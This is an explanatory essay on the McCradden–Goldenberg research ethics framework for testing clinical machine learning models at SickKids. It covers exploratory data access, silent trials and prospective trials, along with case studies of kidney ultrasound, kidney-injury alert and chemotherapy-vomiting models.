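# The McCradden–Goldenberg research ethics framework for bringing machine learning into clinical care

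## Why the authors treat clinical machine learning as research

A machine learning model is a program that finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Hospitals can use such a model to estimate from a patient's record how likely the patient is to develop an infection or die in intensive care. *A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning* (McCradden, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that hospitals test these models under the kind of ethical oversight that governs research on people. The team, based mainly at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids), includes the bioethicist Melissa McCradden and the computer scientist Anna Goldenberg. Under this proposal, developers first explore existing patient data. They then run the model on current patients without affecting their care, in what is called a silent trial. Clinicians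 see the model's outputs only after that, in a study that measures the effect.

Canadian hospitals must send research on people to an ethics board, but not projects that aim only to improve their own services. The proposal depends on whether a new model counts as research or as service improvement, and much of the argument is about that question.

### Good scores on stored records

Developers usually build a model from a hospital's existing records and keep some back to test it. A common score is the AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients who had the outcome above patients who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. A model can have a high AUROC without being useful to doctors. *Do no harm* (Wiens, Saria, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2019) discusses a popular benchmark task, predicting deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care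 data, on which models had come close to 0.9. Part of that score can come from recognising the signs of end-of-life care, in which case the model ranks dying patients correctly but gives their doctors no new information.

Their other examples are just as mundane. One model for predicting *Clostridium difficile*, a gut infection that patients often catch in hospital, linked high risk to oral vancomycin. Vancomycin treats the infection, so the model was in effect detecting cases that doctors already suspected. Clinicians spotted this when they read through the list of drugs, and the developers retrained the model on data that stopped two days before diagnosis. In chest X-ray datasets, images of the same patient can end up in both the training set and the test set, which inflates the test score. Some variables that were associated with higher infection risk at one hospital were protective at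 another.

The results of even a clean test go out of date as populations, treatments and the definitions of conditions change. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the roadmap's co-authors, said in the University of Toronto's *Framework stresses responsible machine learning* that health care is "not a static data set that you can pull once". The resulting gap between a model's training data and the data it is later used on is called dataset drift.

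The AUROC, a ranking score, also does not capture what Wiens and colleagues call the "number needed to benefit", which is the number of patients a model must flag to find one true case, multiplied by the number of true cases clinicians must treat for one patient to benefit. If a model flags five patients per true case, and treatment helps one true case in four, staff answer twenty alerts for each patient who benefits. The first factor depends on the alert threshold, and the second depends on how well the treatment works.

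Hospitals nonetheless adopt tools whose testing no ethics board has reviewed. Levi, Bernstein and Waeiss (2022), in *Broadening the Ethical Scope*, a commentary on the framework, quote McCradden and colleagues as writing that "many applications of technology in medicine are validated without research ethics oversight". According to the commentary, McCradden and colleagues also concede that review is mandatory only for publicly funded research, while most development of these tools is privately funded.

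### What an ethics board reviews

A research ethics board (REB), called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, is a committee that reviews research on people before it starts. Its members weigh the risks to participants against the value of the knowledge the study could produce, check the arrangements for consent and privacy, and can send a study back for changes or refuse it.

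Canada's national policy defines research as work that aims to add to knowledge through "disciplined inquiry" or systematic investigation, according to the *Guidelines for Determining if a Project is Research or Quality Improvement* (2025) from Ontario's William Osler Health System. US regulations add that the investigation must aim at generalizable knowledge. The Canadian policy exempts quality improvement, which is work a hospital does to make its own services better, from review by a research ethics board. Under the procedure at Providence Research (2025) in Vancouver, the exemption holds even when a project uses research methods. Two teams could therefore run the same before-and-after comparison of the same alert, and a team that only wanted to improve its own ward would not need the board's review.

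When a research project poses only *minimal risk*, meaning no more than people meet in daily life or routine care, an ethics board may grant a *consent waiver*, which lets researchers proceed without asking each patient. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials, an American guide to trials in everyday care, the criteria for using identifiable health data under a waiver include that the risk is minimal and that the research would be impracticable without the waiver. A team that trains a model on years of old records will often need a waiver to do the research, since it cannot track down every former patient.

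*Clinical equipoise* is genuine uncertainty among experts about which of two options is better for patients. It is the usual justification for giving some patients one option and others the alternative. If cardiologists already knew that an alert saved lives, it would be wrong to withhold it from half the patients in a trial, and if they knew that it misled doctors, it would be wrong to use it for the other half.

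### The argument, premise by premise

The authors start from the premise that nobody knows whether a new model helps. In the abstract for a talk in the Dalla Lana School of Public Health's *JCB Bioethics Seminar Series 2020-21* (2020), three of them wrote that the promise of any novel intervention "must be proven empirically". The failures described above support this, as does McCradden's experience. In the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI*, she calls the silent trial at SickKids the "algorithm graveyard". This is her impression, and she gives no count of the models that failed, but she watched them go through the trial.

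The next premise is that finding out takes systematic inquiry, and that the inquiry may expose patients to risk. The risk comes from what staff do with a prediction. A false alarm can lead to a costly intervention for someone unlikely to benefit, and a clinician may defer to a wrong output. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, and McCradden and colleagues cite several studies on it. Goldenberg's list of the field's shortcomings, in SickKids' *Anna Goldenberg*, includes the "feedback loop of error" that follows when hospitals adopt imperfect models.

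The size of these risks is less clear. While a model runs silently, patients' care does not change, and the main risk is that their data will be exposed. Once clinicians see the model's outputs, the risk can be hard for even specialists to judge. The framework paper cites a randomised trial of electronic alerts for acute kidney injury, led by F. P. Wilson, and Wilson's essay on "the challenge of minimal risk" in such trials.

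Medicine already has rules for studies that put some people at risk in order to learn something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* treats the question of when it is acceptable to expose some individuals to risks of harm as the field's central ethical challenge. Medicine addresses this question through review boards, consent rules and equipoise, and testing a model raises it too. Levi and colleagues single out and praise equipoise as the framework's moral justification for trials on people.

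McCradden and colleagues conclude that hospitals should adapt those rules rather than replace them. In a passage that Levi and colleagues quote, they write that the existing system of oversight "can be adapted to health care ML". They say in their abstract that the changes should keep the ethical rigour and the protection of individuals. But the proponents of "systemic oversight" had argued, in a post for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, that the current system protects people as autonomous and physically vulnerable beings, and that research on their data needs a "novel regulatory mindset". McCradden partly agrees. She says of the silent trial that "there really is no equivalent to it in traditional research", so adapting the rules means writing some new ones for at least that stage.

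### The case for calling it quality improvement

The seminar abstract calls quality improvement "the competing framework", and there is a serious case for it. A hospital that builds a model from its own records, tunes it to its wards and uses it on its patients is trying to improve its service. It would be odd to delay that improvement until a committee has met, and many ethicists regard improving care as a duty in itself. Ruth Faden and colleagues, whom the 2022 paper cites, proposed an ethics for the "learning health care system", which studies its own care while providing it, and presented their proposal as a departure from traditional research ethics. Models also need monitoring and correction for as long as they run, which looks more like maintenance than a trial with an end date.

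Review boards have accepted this reasoning. The Huntsman Cancer Institute in Utah and the company Flatiron Health prospectively tested a model that helped staff find patients who might be eligible for hospital-level care at home. The team wrote a protocol and submitted it to the University of Utah's review board. *A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions applied to risk prediction in oncology* reports that the board ruled the project was quality improvement, did not meet the federal definition of human subjects research and needed no IRB oversight.

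The authors first reply that a new model needs proof, because a hospital can improve its service only with a tool that works, and it isn't yet known whether the model does. They also point to two practical advantages. Developers can follow the existing research ethics process, and keeping to established legal and ethical standards gives patients and clinicians a reason to trust the result.

This reply works better against some versions of the rival view than others. It does not show that the word "research" fits, because Canadian policy exempts quality improvement whatever its methods, and a hospital may sincerely want only to improve a ward. The finding that models transfer poorly between hospitals slightly helps the rival view. If a result from Toronto is weak evidence about Utah, then a test in Toronto produces local knowledge, which is the purpose of quality improvement. But the same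 finding means that no hospital can rely on another's proof of safety, so each new site begins without knowing whether the model is safe there, and its own patients bear the risk. The case for treating the work as research is strongest when it rests on this combination of uncertainty and risk, and weaker when it rests on how systematic the work is.

Projects exempt from REB review can also still receive ethical oversight. Alberta Innovates' *ARECCI Ethics Screening Tool* (2025) opens with the question of whether quality improvement projects should be assessed for their risk to people too. Toronto's University Health Network went further and built a separate committee for them. In *The Development and Implementation of a Quality Improvement Review Committee (QIRC)*, McMillan, Tosoni and colleagues (2024) explain that practice had varied in how, or even whether, such projects received ethical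 oversight. The committee has reviewed more than 840 projects since 2020. A hospital with such a committee could call its models quality improvement and still catch the dangerous ones. But it would not automatically adopt the other requirements of research, such as equipoise before a comparison begins.

Others would apply the research label beyond a trial period. *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?* argues that a model that keeps learning after deployment should count as research for as long as it does so, and the patients it affects as research subjects. Hospitals still have to classify projects one at a time. Island Health, a health authority in British Columbia, asks its AI teams near the start of its guidance whether their work is research or quality improvement.

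### From the 2019 roadmap to the framework

The line of work began among computer scientists. Shortly before a 2018 conference on machine learning for health care, an interdisciplinary group met to discuss why so few models reached patients. The meeting led to *Do no harm*, a seven-step roadmap from choosing a problem to reaching the market, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2019. *Do no harm* called for running a system in "silent" mode before integrating it into care, with experts reviewing live predictions that nobody acts on. It also called for developers to bring in ethicists early, but it did not place the seven steps under the oversight of a research ethics board.

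The idea of treating clinical machine learning as research came from the bioethicists. McCradden traces it to the start of her postdoctoral research with Goldenberg, whom she credits as "the first to publicise the importance of silent trials". *Clinical research underlies ethical integration of healthcare artificial intelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine* in September 2020, proposed that familiar concepts from research ethics could guide these tools into practice. McCradden wrote it with the cardiologist Elizabeth Stephenson and the bioethicist James Anderson, both at SickKids. The three gave the Toronto seminar that November and described a three-phase pipeline "implemented recently" at the hospital. SickKids had therefore been using a version of the framework for at least fourteen months when the full framework appeared online in January 2022.

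Goldenberg was the roadmap's senior author and one of its two corresponding authors, and shared equal credit with Jenna Wiens and Suchi Saria. She is the sixth of seven authors on the 2022 paper, and did not sign the 2020 comment or speak at the seminar. She is a professor of computer science at the University of Toronto and a senior scientist at SickKids, where she has held a chair in biomedical informatics and artificial intelligence since 2018.

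Her best-known public statement on the subject appeared in SickKids' *Global, collaborative effort leads to development of a world-first roadmap* (2019), when the roadmap was released. She said that most machine learning solutions were "being developed in silos, away from the real-world clinical problems and settings" they would affect. Her example was sepsis, a dangerous complication of infection. Developers would probably have built a prediction model on adult data, and it would probably not suit children, whose symptoms can differ. Her criticism of how people build models supports testing them where they will be used, but it does not address which committee should be in charge.

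Goldenberg's more recent statements are about deployment. When SickKids launched its hospital-wide AI program in 2025, she spoke as co-lead of the service that assesses AI systems before use and stressed the range of people involved, "from legal, ethics and IT to nursing, engineering and computer science". That year she also co-signed *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025), a *Nature Medicine* paper that identifies the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap and presents the silent trial as a way to collect that evidence. SickKids still lists her as co-lead in 2026. Hospital policy now requires the service to assess every AI system before it is used in clinical care or in clinical or business operations, whether SickKids built it or bought it.

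## What the three stages require

A research ethics board examines different things at each of the three stages McCradden and colleagues propose, because the main danger shifts from loss of privacy to wrong treatment once clinicians see a model's outputs.

### Exploratory data access

A conventional research protocol sets out the hypothesis, the outcome that will test it and the number of patients needed before the study begins. A team building a model usually cannot specify all this in advance. For example, a team that wants to predict which children in intensive care will deteriorate does not know at the start which measurements will help, how many hours ahead it can make a prediction, or even how best to define deterioration from the record. It finds out by trying many versions of the model and keeping the one that scores best.

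McCradden and colleagues call the first stage "exploratory, hypothesis-generating data access". The resulting hypothesis is roughly that the chosen model will do as well on the hospital's future patients as it did on past ones.

The team has no fixed analysis plan for a board to assess, so oversight has to focus on who may use the records, for what purpose and under what protection. According to Levi and colleagues, the framework paper offers a data governance framework for this stage and relies on it to answer the worry that much medical technology escapes research ethics review. They object that such governance is not yet standard practice.

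A separate three-stage scheme shows more concretely what a board can check. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) describes it as policy at several academic medical centres. The first stage covers building a model on de-identified records, which have had names and other identifying details removed. Boards check whether the de-identification is adequate, how the team secures the data and where the data came from. They also ask about incidental findings, such as a tumour that turns up in a training image, which are difficult to handle because the team cannot warn a patient it cannot identify. These studies usually qualify for lighter forms of review because they pose minimal risk, but only if nothing in them affects anyone's care.

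Patients contribute only their records at this stage, and a team that needs identifiable ones will often ask the board to waive consent. Equipoise does not apply yet, because nobody receives or misses an intervention. The work is justified because it may produce useful knowledge and the risk to privacy is small if the governance is good.

A good score on held-back records is enough to justify moving to a silent trial, because that stage adds little risk, but it would be a poor reason to let the model influence treatment. A SickKids urology team, for example, held back a random fifth of its ultrasound data and began a silent trial once its model had done well on that fifth.

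### The silent trial

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022), which Goldenberg and McCradden co-authored, describes how the team ran the second stage. The model was meant to predict from an infant's kidney ultrasound whether a swollen kidney would need surgery. During the trial, the clinic treated children as usual. A separate research team ran the images through the model, recorded the predictions without showing them to the clinicians, and later looked up which children the surgeons had decided to operate on.

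Hiding the outputs protects patients from a model that may be wrong, and it also keeps the outputs from affecting the outcomes used to judge the model. The developers judged the kidney model by whether a child eventually had surgery. A surgeon who saw a high score might operate because of it, and the score would then look correct. A model that predicts deterioration can instead look less accurate than it is. If staff respond to a warning and the patient recovers, the useful warning is counted as a false alarm.

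A silent trial exposes some very basic faults. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes software for running models inside a hospital's electronic records, lists broken data connections among them. Developers often train a model on one database and run it on another, and a silent trial shows whether the right data are arriving. It can also expose a badly chosen test group. If developers leave out every patient who went home within a day, they measure the model's performance on a group that nobody can identify at admission, when the model has to make its prediction. The mistake is easy to miss when testing on stored records because they already include the discharge date.

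Kwong and colleagues add that live data can arrive late or incomplete. Their model's AUROC fell from 0.90 on stored records to 0.50, no better than chance, on current patients. A silent trial also lets a team check whether the model works equally well for different groups of patients, how long staff need to get a prediction, and whether families would accept the tool.

Withholding a model's predictions from clinicians during the silent trial is an ethical problem if the model turns out to be right, because a child may be getting worse while a correct warning sits in a research database. The defence is that nobody can yet tell that warning from a false one, and acting on it would expose the child to an untested tool. This defence weakens as good results come in, so an ethics board has reason to ask in advance how long the trial will last.

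A silent trial may not qualify for a waiver of consent. Kwong and colleagues call it a "minimal risk environment", which would meet one condition for a waiver. Another condition is that asking for consent is impracticable, which is harder to argue when the families are in the clinic, and the SickKids team did give families a questionnaire after their visits. A team could still argue that refusals would make its group of patients unrepresentative, so it might overlook poor performance for some children.

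Hospitals elsewhere run silent trials too. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. Its definition requires developers to leave the system unchanged, or "frozen", during the test. The SickKids team, however, used the first set of silent results to find out what had gone wrong, then repaired its model and retrained it on the old and new data together.

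A team can use a silent trial to both evaluate and repair a model, as long as it then tests the repaired version on new patients, because data used to repair the model can no longer provide an independent test of it. Kwong and colleagues ran a second silent trial for that purpose. A board that approves a silent trial therefore needs to know whether the team plans to measure a finished model or keep developing it.

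Kwong and colleagues suggest questions to help a team decide whether its results justify moving to the third stage. The questions cover dataset drift, bias, feasibility, and the attitudes of patients and staff. They also chose a cut-off score before testing, aiming to catch 90% of the obstructed kidneys, because they considered a missed case particularly harmful. Fixing the cut-off allowed them to test the yes-or-no decision a clinician would face, which the AUROC doesn't do because it measures only how well the model ranks cases.

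Such questions leave much to a board's judgement, and boards seem to want more guidance. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* presents a different three-stage scheme from the Toronto one, which its developers revised after meetings with more than 20 institutions. A common request was for a more precise account of when a study moves from one stage to the next.

### Prospective clinical evaluation

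In the third stage, a wrong output can change what happens to a patient. The framework justifies allowing this by equipoise, which depends heavily on the results of the silent trial. If the model did badly, experts have little reason to expect a benefit, and a board should refuse the study. If it did well, they have some reason to expect a benefit but still do not know whether there will be one, because a model can predict an outcome without improving it. Staff may ignore a correct warning, already know about the problem, or have no effective treatment to offer. *DEPLOYR* likewise treats a model's causal effect on clinical and operational outcomes as its ultimate test, and more accuracy measurements cannot establish that effect.

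By this stage the team has a hypothesis and can write a conventional protocol. A good example is a trial that McCradden and colleagues cite, *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). It tested a pop-up that told clinicians when a patient's kidney function had dropped abruptly. The researchers expected 24.5% of such patients to get worse, need dialysis or die within 14 days. They decided the alert would have to cut that figure by a fifth to be worth the interruption, and calculated that they needed 6,030 patients to detect such a change.

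McCradden and colleagues say their pathway can accommodate designs "from observational to controlled trials". Earlier studies of kidney alerts show why the choice matters. Wilson and colleagues describe a study of 64,512 patients in which the death rate fell from 10.2% to 9.4% after a decision support system was introduced. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that care was improving anyway. A British trial covering 24,059 episodes of kidney injury used a stepped-wedge design, in which sites switch to the new system at different, randomly chosen times. Patients went home sooner, but their risk of death did not change. The systems were not identical, so the designs may not account for the whole difference. Still, a board that accepts an observational study because it is easier to run should expect a less certain answer.

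Researchers also have to decide whom to randomise. Wilson and colleagues randomised patients because each one is looked after by many clinicians, and the typical patient's alerts reached seven of them. But a doctor who sees alerts for some patients may become better at spotting kidney injury in the others, which would hide a real benefit. The team looked for a change in the alert's effect over time and found none.

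### Is an alert a minimal risk?

The need for individual consent in the third stage depends largely on whether showing clinicians a prediction counts as minimal risk. If it does not, the team cannot rely on a waiver and must ask each patient. Alerts seem harmless because they only give clinicians information that they can ignore. The kidney trial directly tests that view, because two institutional review boards approved it as a minimal-risk study.

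The trial ran for about 22 months from March 2018 in six hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System in the north-eastern United States. Software enrolled adult inpatients when their blood tests met the standard criteria for acute kidney injury, and randomly assigned each to one of two groups. For about half the patients, the pop-up appeared with a link to a set of tests whenever a clinician with authority to order treatment opened the chart. For the rest, the software recorded the same alert for the researchers without showing it to clinicians.

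The researchers had a waiver of consent for two reasons. The alert seemed unlikely to affect patients' welfare, and asking for consent would have meant telling the comparison group about the diagnosis in the alert. The second reason would apply even if the alert were risky, so requiring individual consent can make such a trial impossible to interpret.

Sue Coons, reporting for Relias Media, writes that the team expected broad improvement in care and probably a smaller benefit to patients' health. The health benefit did not appear. Among patients with the alert, 21.3% got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of those without it, and 8.9% of each group died within 14 days. Inaccuracy cannot explain this, because only 11 of the 6,030 patients did not have kidney injury, all through laboratory errors. An alert this accurate would probably have passed a silent trial, yet it did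 not help patients overall, which is the trial's best evidence for having a third stage.

The results differed by type of hospital. In the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients with the alert died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 without it (8.6%). The relative risk was 1.82 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.72), which fell to 1.58 (1.08 to 2.31) after adjusting for differences between the patients. In the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died with the alert than without it, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

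Two facts suggest that the harm was real. Before the alert went live at either of the two sites, the researchers had already planned to compare hospitals. The death rate without the alert also matched those hospitals' rate from two years before the trial, so an unusually low death rate in the comparison group does not explain the gap. However, the researchers grouped the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, and they never found a mechanism. They examined extra fluids, drug exposure and the burden of other alerts, and none of these accounted for the deaths.

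Wilson and colleagues call the finding "hypothesis generating", but they also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect" for this alert. That claim is stronger than the evidence allows. The figures do not establish that the alert killed anyone, but they make it hard for a board to presume that an alert is safe because it only provides information. Coons reports that the researchers and the boards reconsidered what counts as minimal risk in such studies.

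The researchers left intravenous fluids off the alert's list of suggested orders, which they limited to tests and procedures they considered minimal risk. Clinicians still ordered fluids more often with the alert (38.4% of patients) than without it (34.8%), so restricting an alert's suggestions does not prevent staff from ordering other treatments after reading it. An independent safety board reviewed the data four times during the trial, but never hospital by hospital. The two sites with the higher death rates had only 13% of the patients, so the board could easily have missed a problem there in the combined data. For a similar trial, a review board could require separate monitoring of each site.

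The alert applied a fixed rule to a blood test, so the result only partly applies to machine learning. A predictive model would add errors of its own, which this alert hardly had, so minimal risk would be harder to assume. But a model could also give clinicians more information to act on. Wilson and colleagues point out that their alert gave no patient-specific recommendations, unlike a successful programme for children that identified drugs harmful to the kidneys.

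### Using one stage alone, and after adoption

McCradden and colleagues write that the stages "can apply individually to a variety of ML applications". A hospital that buys a finished model, for instance, has nothing to explore and could begin with a silent trial. A team that only wants to learn whether old records predict relapse could stop after the first stage. Going straight to clinical evaluation is harder to defend because models transfer poorly between hospitals. Without results from a silent trial at the same hospital, there may be little basis for expecting a benefit.

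Using the stages individually also requires boards to approve each one separately. Under the scheme in the orthopaedic guide, a board reviews only the first stage when a team first applies, and each later stage needs a new application or an amendment. Approval to explore records therefore does not allow a team to use a model on patients.

The pathway has no fourth stage for models that a hospital has adopted, although dataset drift continues for as long as a model is in use. A hospital could reuse the second stage by running an updated version silently beside the current one before switching over. Routine monitoring would more naturally fall to hospital management than to an ethics board. CW REB, the board of another Canadian children's hospital, draws a similar boundary in its *Research Ethics Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning Application Submission Checklist* (2026), where it says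 that the ethical use of AI extends "well beyond the scope of REB review". The checklist is mainly for teams that create new algorithms or apply the outputs in clinical decisions.

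## How SickKids has used the pathway

The best-documented use of the pathway at SickKids is the silent trial of the kidney ultrasound model. Kwong and colleagues published enough detail to show why the model failed on current patients.

### A model that flagged every kidney

Hydronephrosis is the swelling of a kidney that does not drain properly. It clears up without treatment in some infants, while others need surgery. To find out which infants need surgery, clinics usually repeat an ultrasound every three to six months for several years. Some children also have a test that involves a radioactive tracer, a needle in a vein and a urinary catheter. An accurate prediction from the first ultrasound could spare some children the invasive test and let others have surgery sooner.

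The developers started with 1,643 kidneys from 294 children, counting each repeat ultrasound as a separate case. When tested on the fifth of the data they had held back, the model identified 92% of the obstructed kidneys (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 69% of the others (its specificity). These figures may be too high, because the same kidney could have been in both the training set and the test set if the developers divided the data by scan rather than by child. The same fault inflated scores in some chest X-ray research.

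The first silent trial ran from August to December 2020 and covered 523 kidneys, of which 136 were obstructed and 387 were not. The model flagged all of them, including the 387 that did not need surgery, so sensitivity rose to 100% and specificity fell to 0%.

The model missed fewer cases, but it raised nearly three false alarms for each correct one. A clinic could avoid missing any cases by flagging every child, which doesn't require a model. Changing the cut-off would not have helped, because the model ranked the kidneys no better than chance (AUROC 0.50).

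The team first suspected a change in the patients. Children in the silent trial were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61 in the original data, and right-sided obstruction was more common. Adding age and side of obstruction to the model barely changed the AUROC. The developers then looked at the image files. The original images were processed JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs, and only some had been processed. The developers put the new images through the original processing steps, but solved the problem only when they also saved the results as JPEGs and reloaded them.

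| Test data | AUROC, images only | AUROC with age and side added |
|---|---|---|
| Stored scans held back from training | 0.90 | not part of the original model |
| First silent trial, before the file repair | 0.50 | slightly higher |
| First silent trial, after the file repair | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Second silent trial | 0.92 | 0.91 |

In their abstract, Kwong and colleagues credit the recovery to corrections for age, side and image format together. However, their figures suggest that the format correction accounted for almost all of it, since the version without age and side did just as well. The dataset drift was therefore more in the hospital's files than in its patients. The original test was unlikely to reveal it because the held-back images came from the same collection of JPEGs as the training images.

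The 0.85 comes from the same 523 kidneys the team used to guide the repair, so the 0.91 from the second silent trial is the independent result. The team also used the second set to decide whether to keep age and side, but the two versions differed by only 0.01, so this choice can't have inflated the score much.

Kwong and colleagues also compared results by sex, kidney side, ultrasound machine and postal code. The final model caught more than 90% of obstructed kidneys in every subgroup. Specificity varied much more but stayed above 50%. They conclude that every group "would benefit from safe and effective streamlined care". That conclusion is too strong, because in a subgroup with specificity just above 50%, the model would flag almost half the unobstructed kidneys, and a silent trial cannot show that any child benefits.

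The hospital approved the study without requiring written consent from parents. The questionnaire after clinic visits asked about their attitudes to AI, including whether they would consider consenting to its use. Of the 44 who answered, 34 said that knowing whether their child would need surgery mattered most, which was what the model aimed to predict. About 68% supported using AI in their care. Others worried that it would replace contact with their doctor, or felt they knew too little about it. The sample is small and nobody had validated the questionnaire, but the team learned from the answers what it would have to explain to families. The answers also suggest that some parents might have refused the silent trial if the researchers had asked.

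A more basic limit is that the paper counted a kidney as obstructed if surgeons operated on it. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that this decision depends partly on the surgeon's judgement, the family's wishes and the guidelines of the day. A high score therefore means that the model's predictions matched decisions made at one hospital. Follow-up was also short for a condition that clinics monitor for years. The paper appeared two years after the first trial began, so some children it counts as unobstructed could have needed surgery later.

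### Intensive care, where the record has no answer

Surgery leaves a record, but when intensive care staff prevent a crisis on their own, the chart may show no event to match a model's warning. Even a silent trial can therefore count a correct warning as a false alarm.

In *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment*, Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2022) designed a trial for a model that estimates a child's risk of deterioration from signals such as heart rate, which it receives continuously from bedside monitors. Goldenberg is the paper's last author and McCradden is a co-author. The developers trained the model on cardiopulmonary arrests because the records had no general label for deterioration. The trial protocol instead uses the judgement of clinicians at the bedside as that label.

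The plan was to run the model for six months in a 42-bed paediatric intensive care unit. With about 200 admissions a month, the trial could cover up to 1,200 patients. The evaluators would be medical trainees who worked in the unit but had no responsibility for patients' care while taking part. A trainee would go to a bed, scan a code, assess the child and enter a risk rating. The software would show the model's estimate, as a curve over time, only after the trainee had entered the rating. The trainee could then drag the latest point on the curve to a more sensible level and write down the reason.

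This trial is less silent than the kidney trial, in which clinicians never saw a prediction. Here some clinicians do see it, and keeping the evaluators separate from the care team protects the patients. A trainee is in an awkward position if the curve rises sharply and the team treating the child has not noticed, so an ethics board would want to know in advance what the trainee should do.

Asking for a rating first is a good safeguard against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. It also lets the researchers measure how much the model's estimate changes a clinician's rating. But Tonekaboni and colleagues plan to measure the model's performance over time against the second rating, which the trainee makes after seeing the curve. If trainees defer to the model, it will look more accurate than it is. The first rating would be a fairer comparison, although a model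 that detects danger before clinicians do would then appear to be wrong.

The hospital's REB waived patient consent because the trial would not change anyone's care and the unit lacked the research staff to ask every patient. A hospital could solve a staffing problem by hiring people, so the second reason is weaker than the one in the Yale kidney-alert trial, where asking patients would have spoiled the comparison.

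Tonekaboni and colleagues published a protocol with some technical tests but no trial results. In one test, half of the data passed through the system in under five seconds, but the slowest tenth took more than a minute. SickKids reports on an undated web page, *Predicting Cardiopulmonary Arrest In Critically Ill Children*, that the model "is being deployed in a silent trial". The team does not appear to have published results from that trial. Several members of the team, including Goldenberg, later described software for this kind of expert checking in Morgenshtern, Verma and colleagues' *RiskFix* (2023).

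### Two models in clinical use

At least two other SickKids models have gone from a silent trial into patient care. Both come from PREDICT, a programme that the hospital launched in 2023 to build models from electronic health records. The oncologists Lillian Sung and Adam Yan lead it.

One model predicts, on the morning after a child is admitted to the cancer service, whether the child will vomit within the next 96 hours. *Development and prospective evaluation of a machine learning model to predict vomiting* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.730 on past data, from a study with 7,408 past admissions. In a silent trial of 340 admissions between May and August 2024, the AUROC was 0.716 (95% confidence interval 0.649 to 0.784), which means the model gave a child who vomited a higher risk than a child who did not about 72% of the time. This performance is modest, but only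 slightly lower than on past data.

One likely reason is that PREDICT draws its data for both development and live use from the same store of cleaned hospital records. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, describe the mismatches they try to remove before a silent trial begins. For example, staff may measure a child's blood pressure at eight o'clock but enter it an hour later. A model trained on the time of measurement would rely on a number that is not yet in the system. In another project, developers planned to predict which heart patients would die or receive a transplant, but then realised that every transplant patient had already been on a waiting list, so doctors would have known they might receive one. They changed the target to death or joining the list.

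In March 2026 the hospital announced that staff were using the vomiting model to guide care. According to SickKids' *AI helps predict and prevent chemotherapy-induced vomiting for kids with cancer*, the silent trial had demonstrated the model's "safety and efficacy". The trial measured accuracy, and it could not have demonstrated safety or efficacy because nobody acted on the predictions. The research paper more cautiously calls the performance "satisfactory" and leaves the effect on vomiting to a later study.

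That study is the third stage of the pathway. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Vomiting Prevention in Children With Cancer* lists an expected enrolment of 1,332 patients. Each morning, pharmacists receive a list of high-risk children, a report on each child and a treatment pathway based on clinical guidelines. They raise these cases with the medical team. The researchers will compare how many children vomit in the year before the model is introduced and the year after. CenterWatch's *Vomiting Prevention in Children With Cancer* lists a start date of March 2025 and an estimated completion date of March 2027.

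Even a clear fall in vomiting would be hard to interpret, because the study introduces the model and the treatment pathway together and also has the usual weakness of a before-and-after comparison. Yan and colleagues note in their roadmap that children often do not receive the anti-vomiting care that guidelines recommend, so reminding pharmacists of the guidelines might help even without predictions. A trial could separate the two effects by giving every pharmacist the pathway but supplying the risk list for only half the patients.

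The other model predicts which children will receive one of nine medications within three months. A child's genes can affect how these drugs work, and genetic test results can take weeks, so a warning gives doctors time to test before they prescribe. SickKids' *AI model helps kids get the right medication sooner* (2026) reports that the model, after its own silent trial, has helped identify almost 80 patients since July 2025. The hospital estimates, without a comparison group, that only one per cent of them would otherwise have had the test.

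A trial of this model is also under way. FindATrial's *Using a machine-learning flag to prompt pharmacogenetic testing in children* describes a plan to enrol 275 inpatients outside intensive care. When the model flags a child, staff offer the test to the family, who can refuse it. According to the trial listing on Syfrah, the main outcome is the share of children receiving one of the drugs who were offered a test before their first dose. A good result would show that the model gets tests to children in time, but not that they suffered fewer side effects or that their treatment worked better.

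SickKids has also described a tool that monitors heart tracings at the bedside and alerts staff to a dangerous rhythm that they often miss. The hospital does not appear to have published evidence that any of these models improved patients' outcomes. The trials of the vomiting and genetic-testing models are not due to finish until 2027.

### Who decides inside the hospital

In the slide presentation *Organizational ethics of AI integration in Health Institutions*, McCradden, then director of AI in medicine at SickKids, describes how the hospital turned its values into policy. McCradden quotes a mother there who asked, "How do I know that's safe for my kid?" and presents two tools. The Clinical Integration Policy for Data Science sets out the pathway for bringing machine learning into care, and JustEFAB (Justice, Equity, Fairness, and Anti-Bias) adds fairness checks to each stage.

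| Stage | Review and advice | Fairness checks under JustEFAB |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory data access | REB data access protocol; Data Trust Committee | Whether the data include the relevant groups; tests of the algorithm's fairness; a plan for ethical decisions |
| Silent trial | REB analysis plan; Child and Youth Advisory Council | An analysis plan for fairness; evaluation of the ethical decisions; equity in tests with users |
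| Prospective clinical evaluation | Ordinary research ethics process | Inclusive recruitment; comparison with existing care |

The slides do not describe the powers of the Data Trust Committee or the youth council, but the order of the fairness checks makes sense. If developers discover early that a group is missing from the data, they can still collect more. Uneven performance on current patients may show up only in a silent trial, and the third stage addresses whether a model treats people more fairly than existing care.

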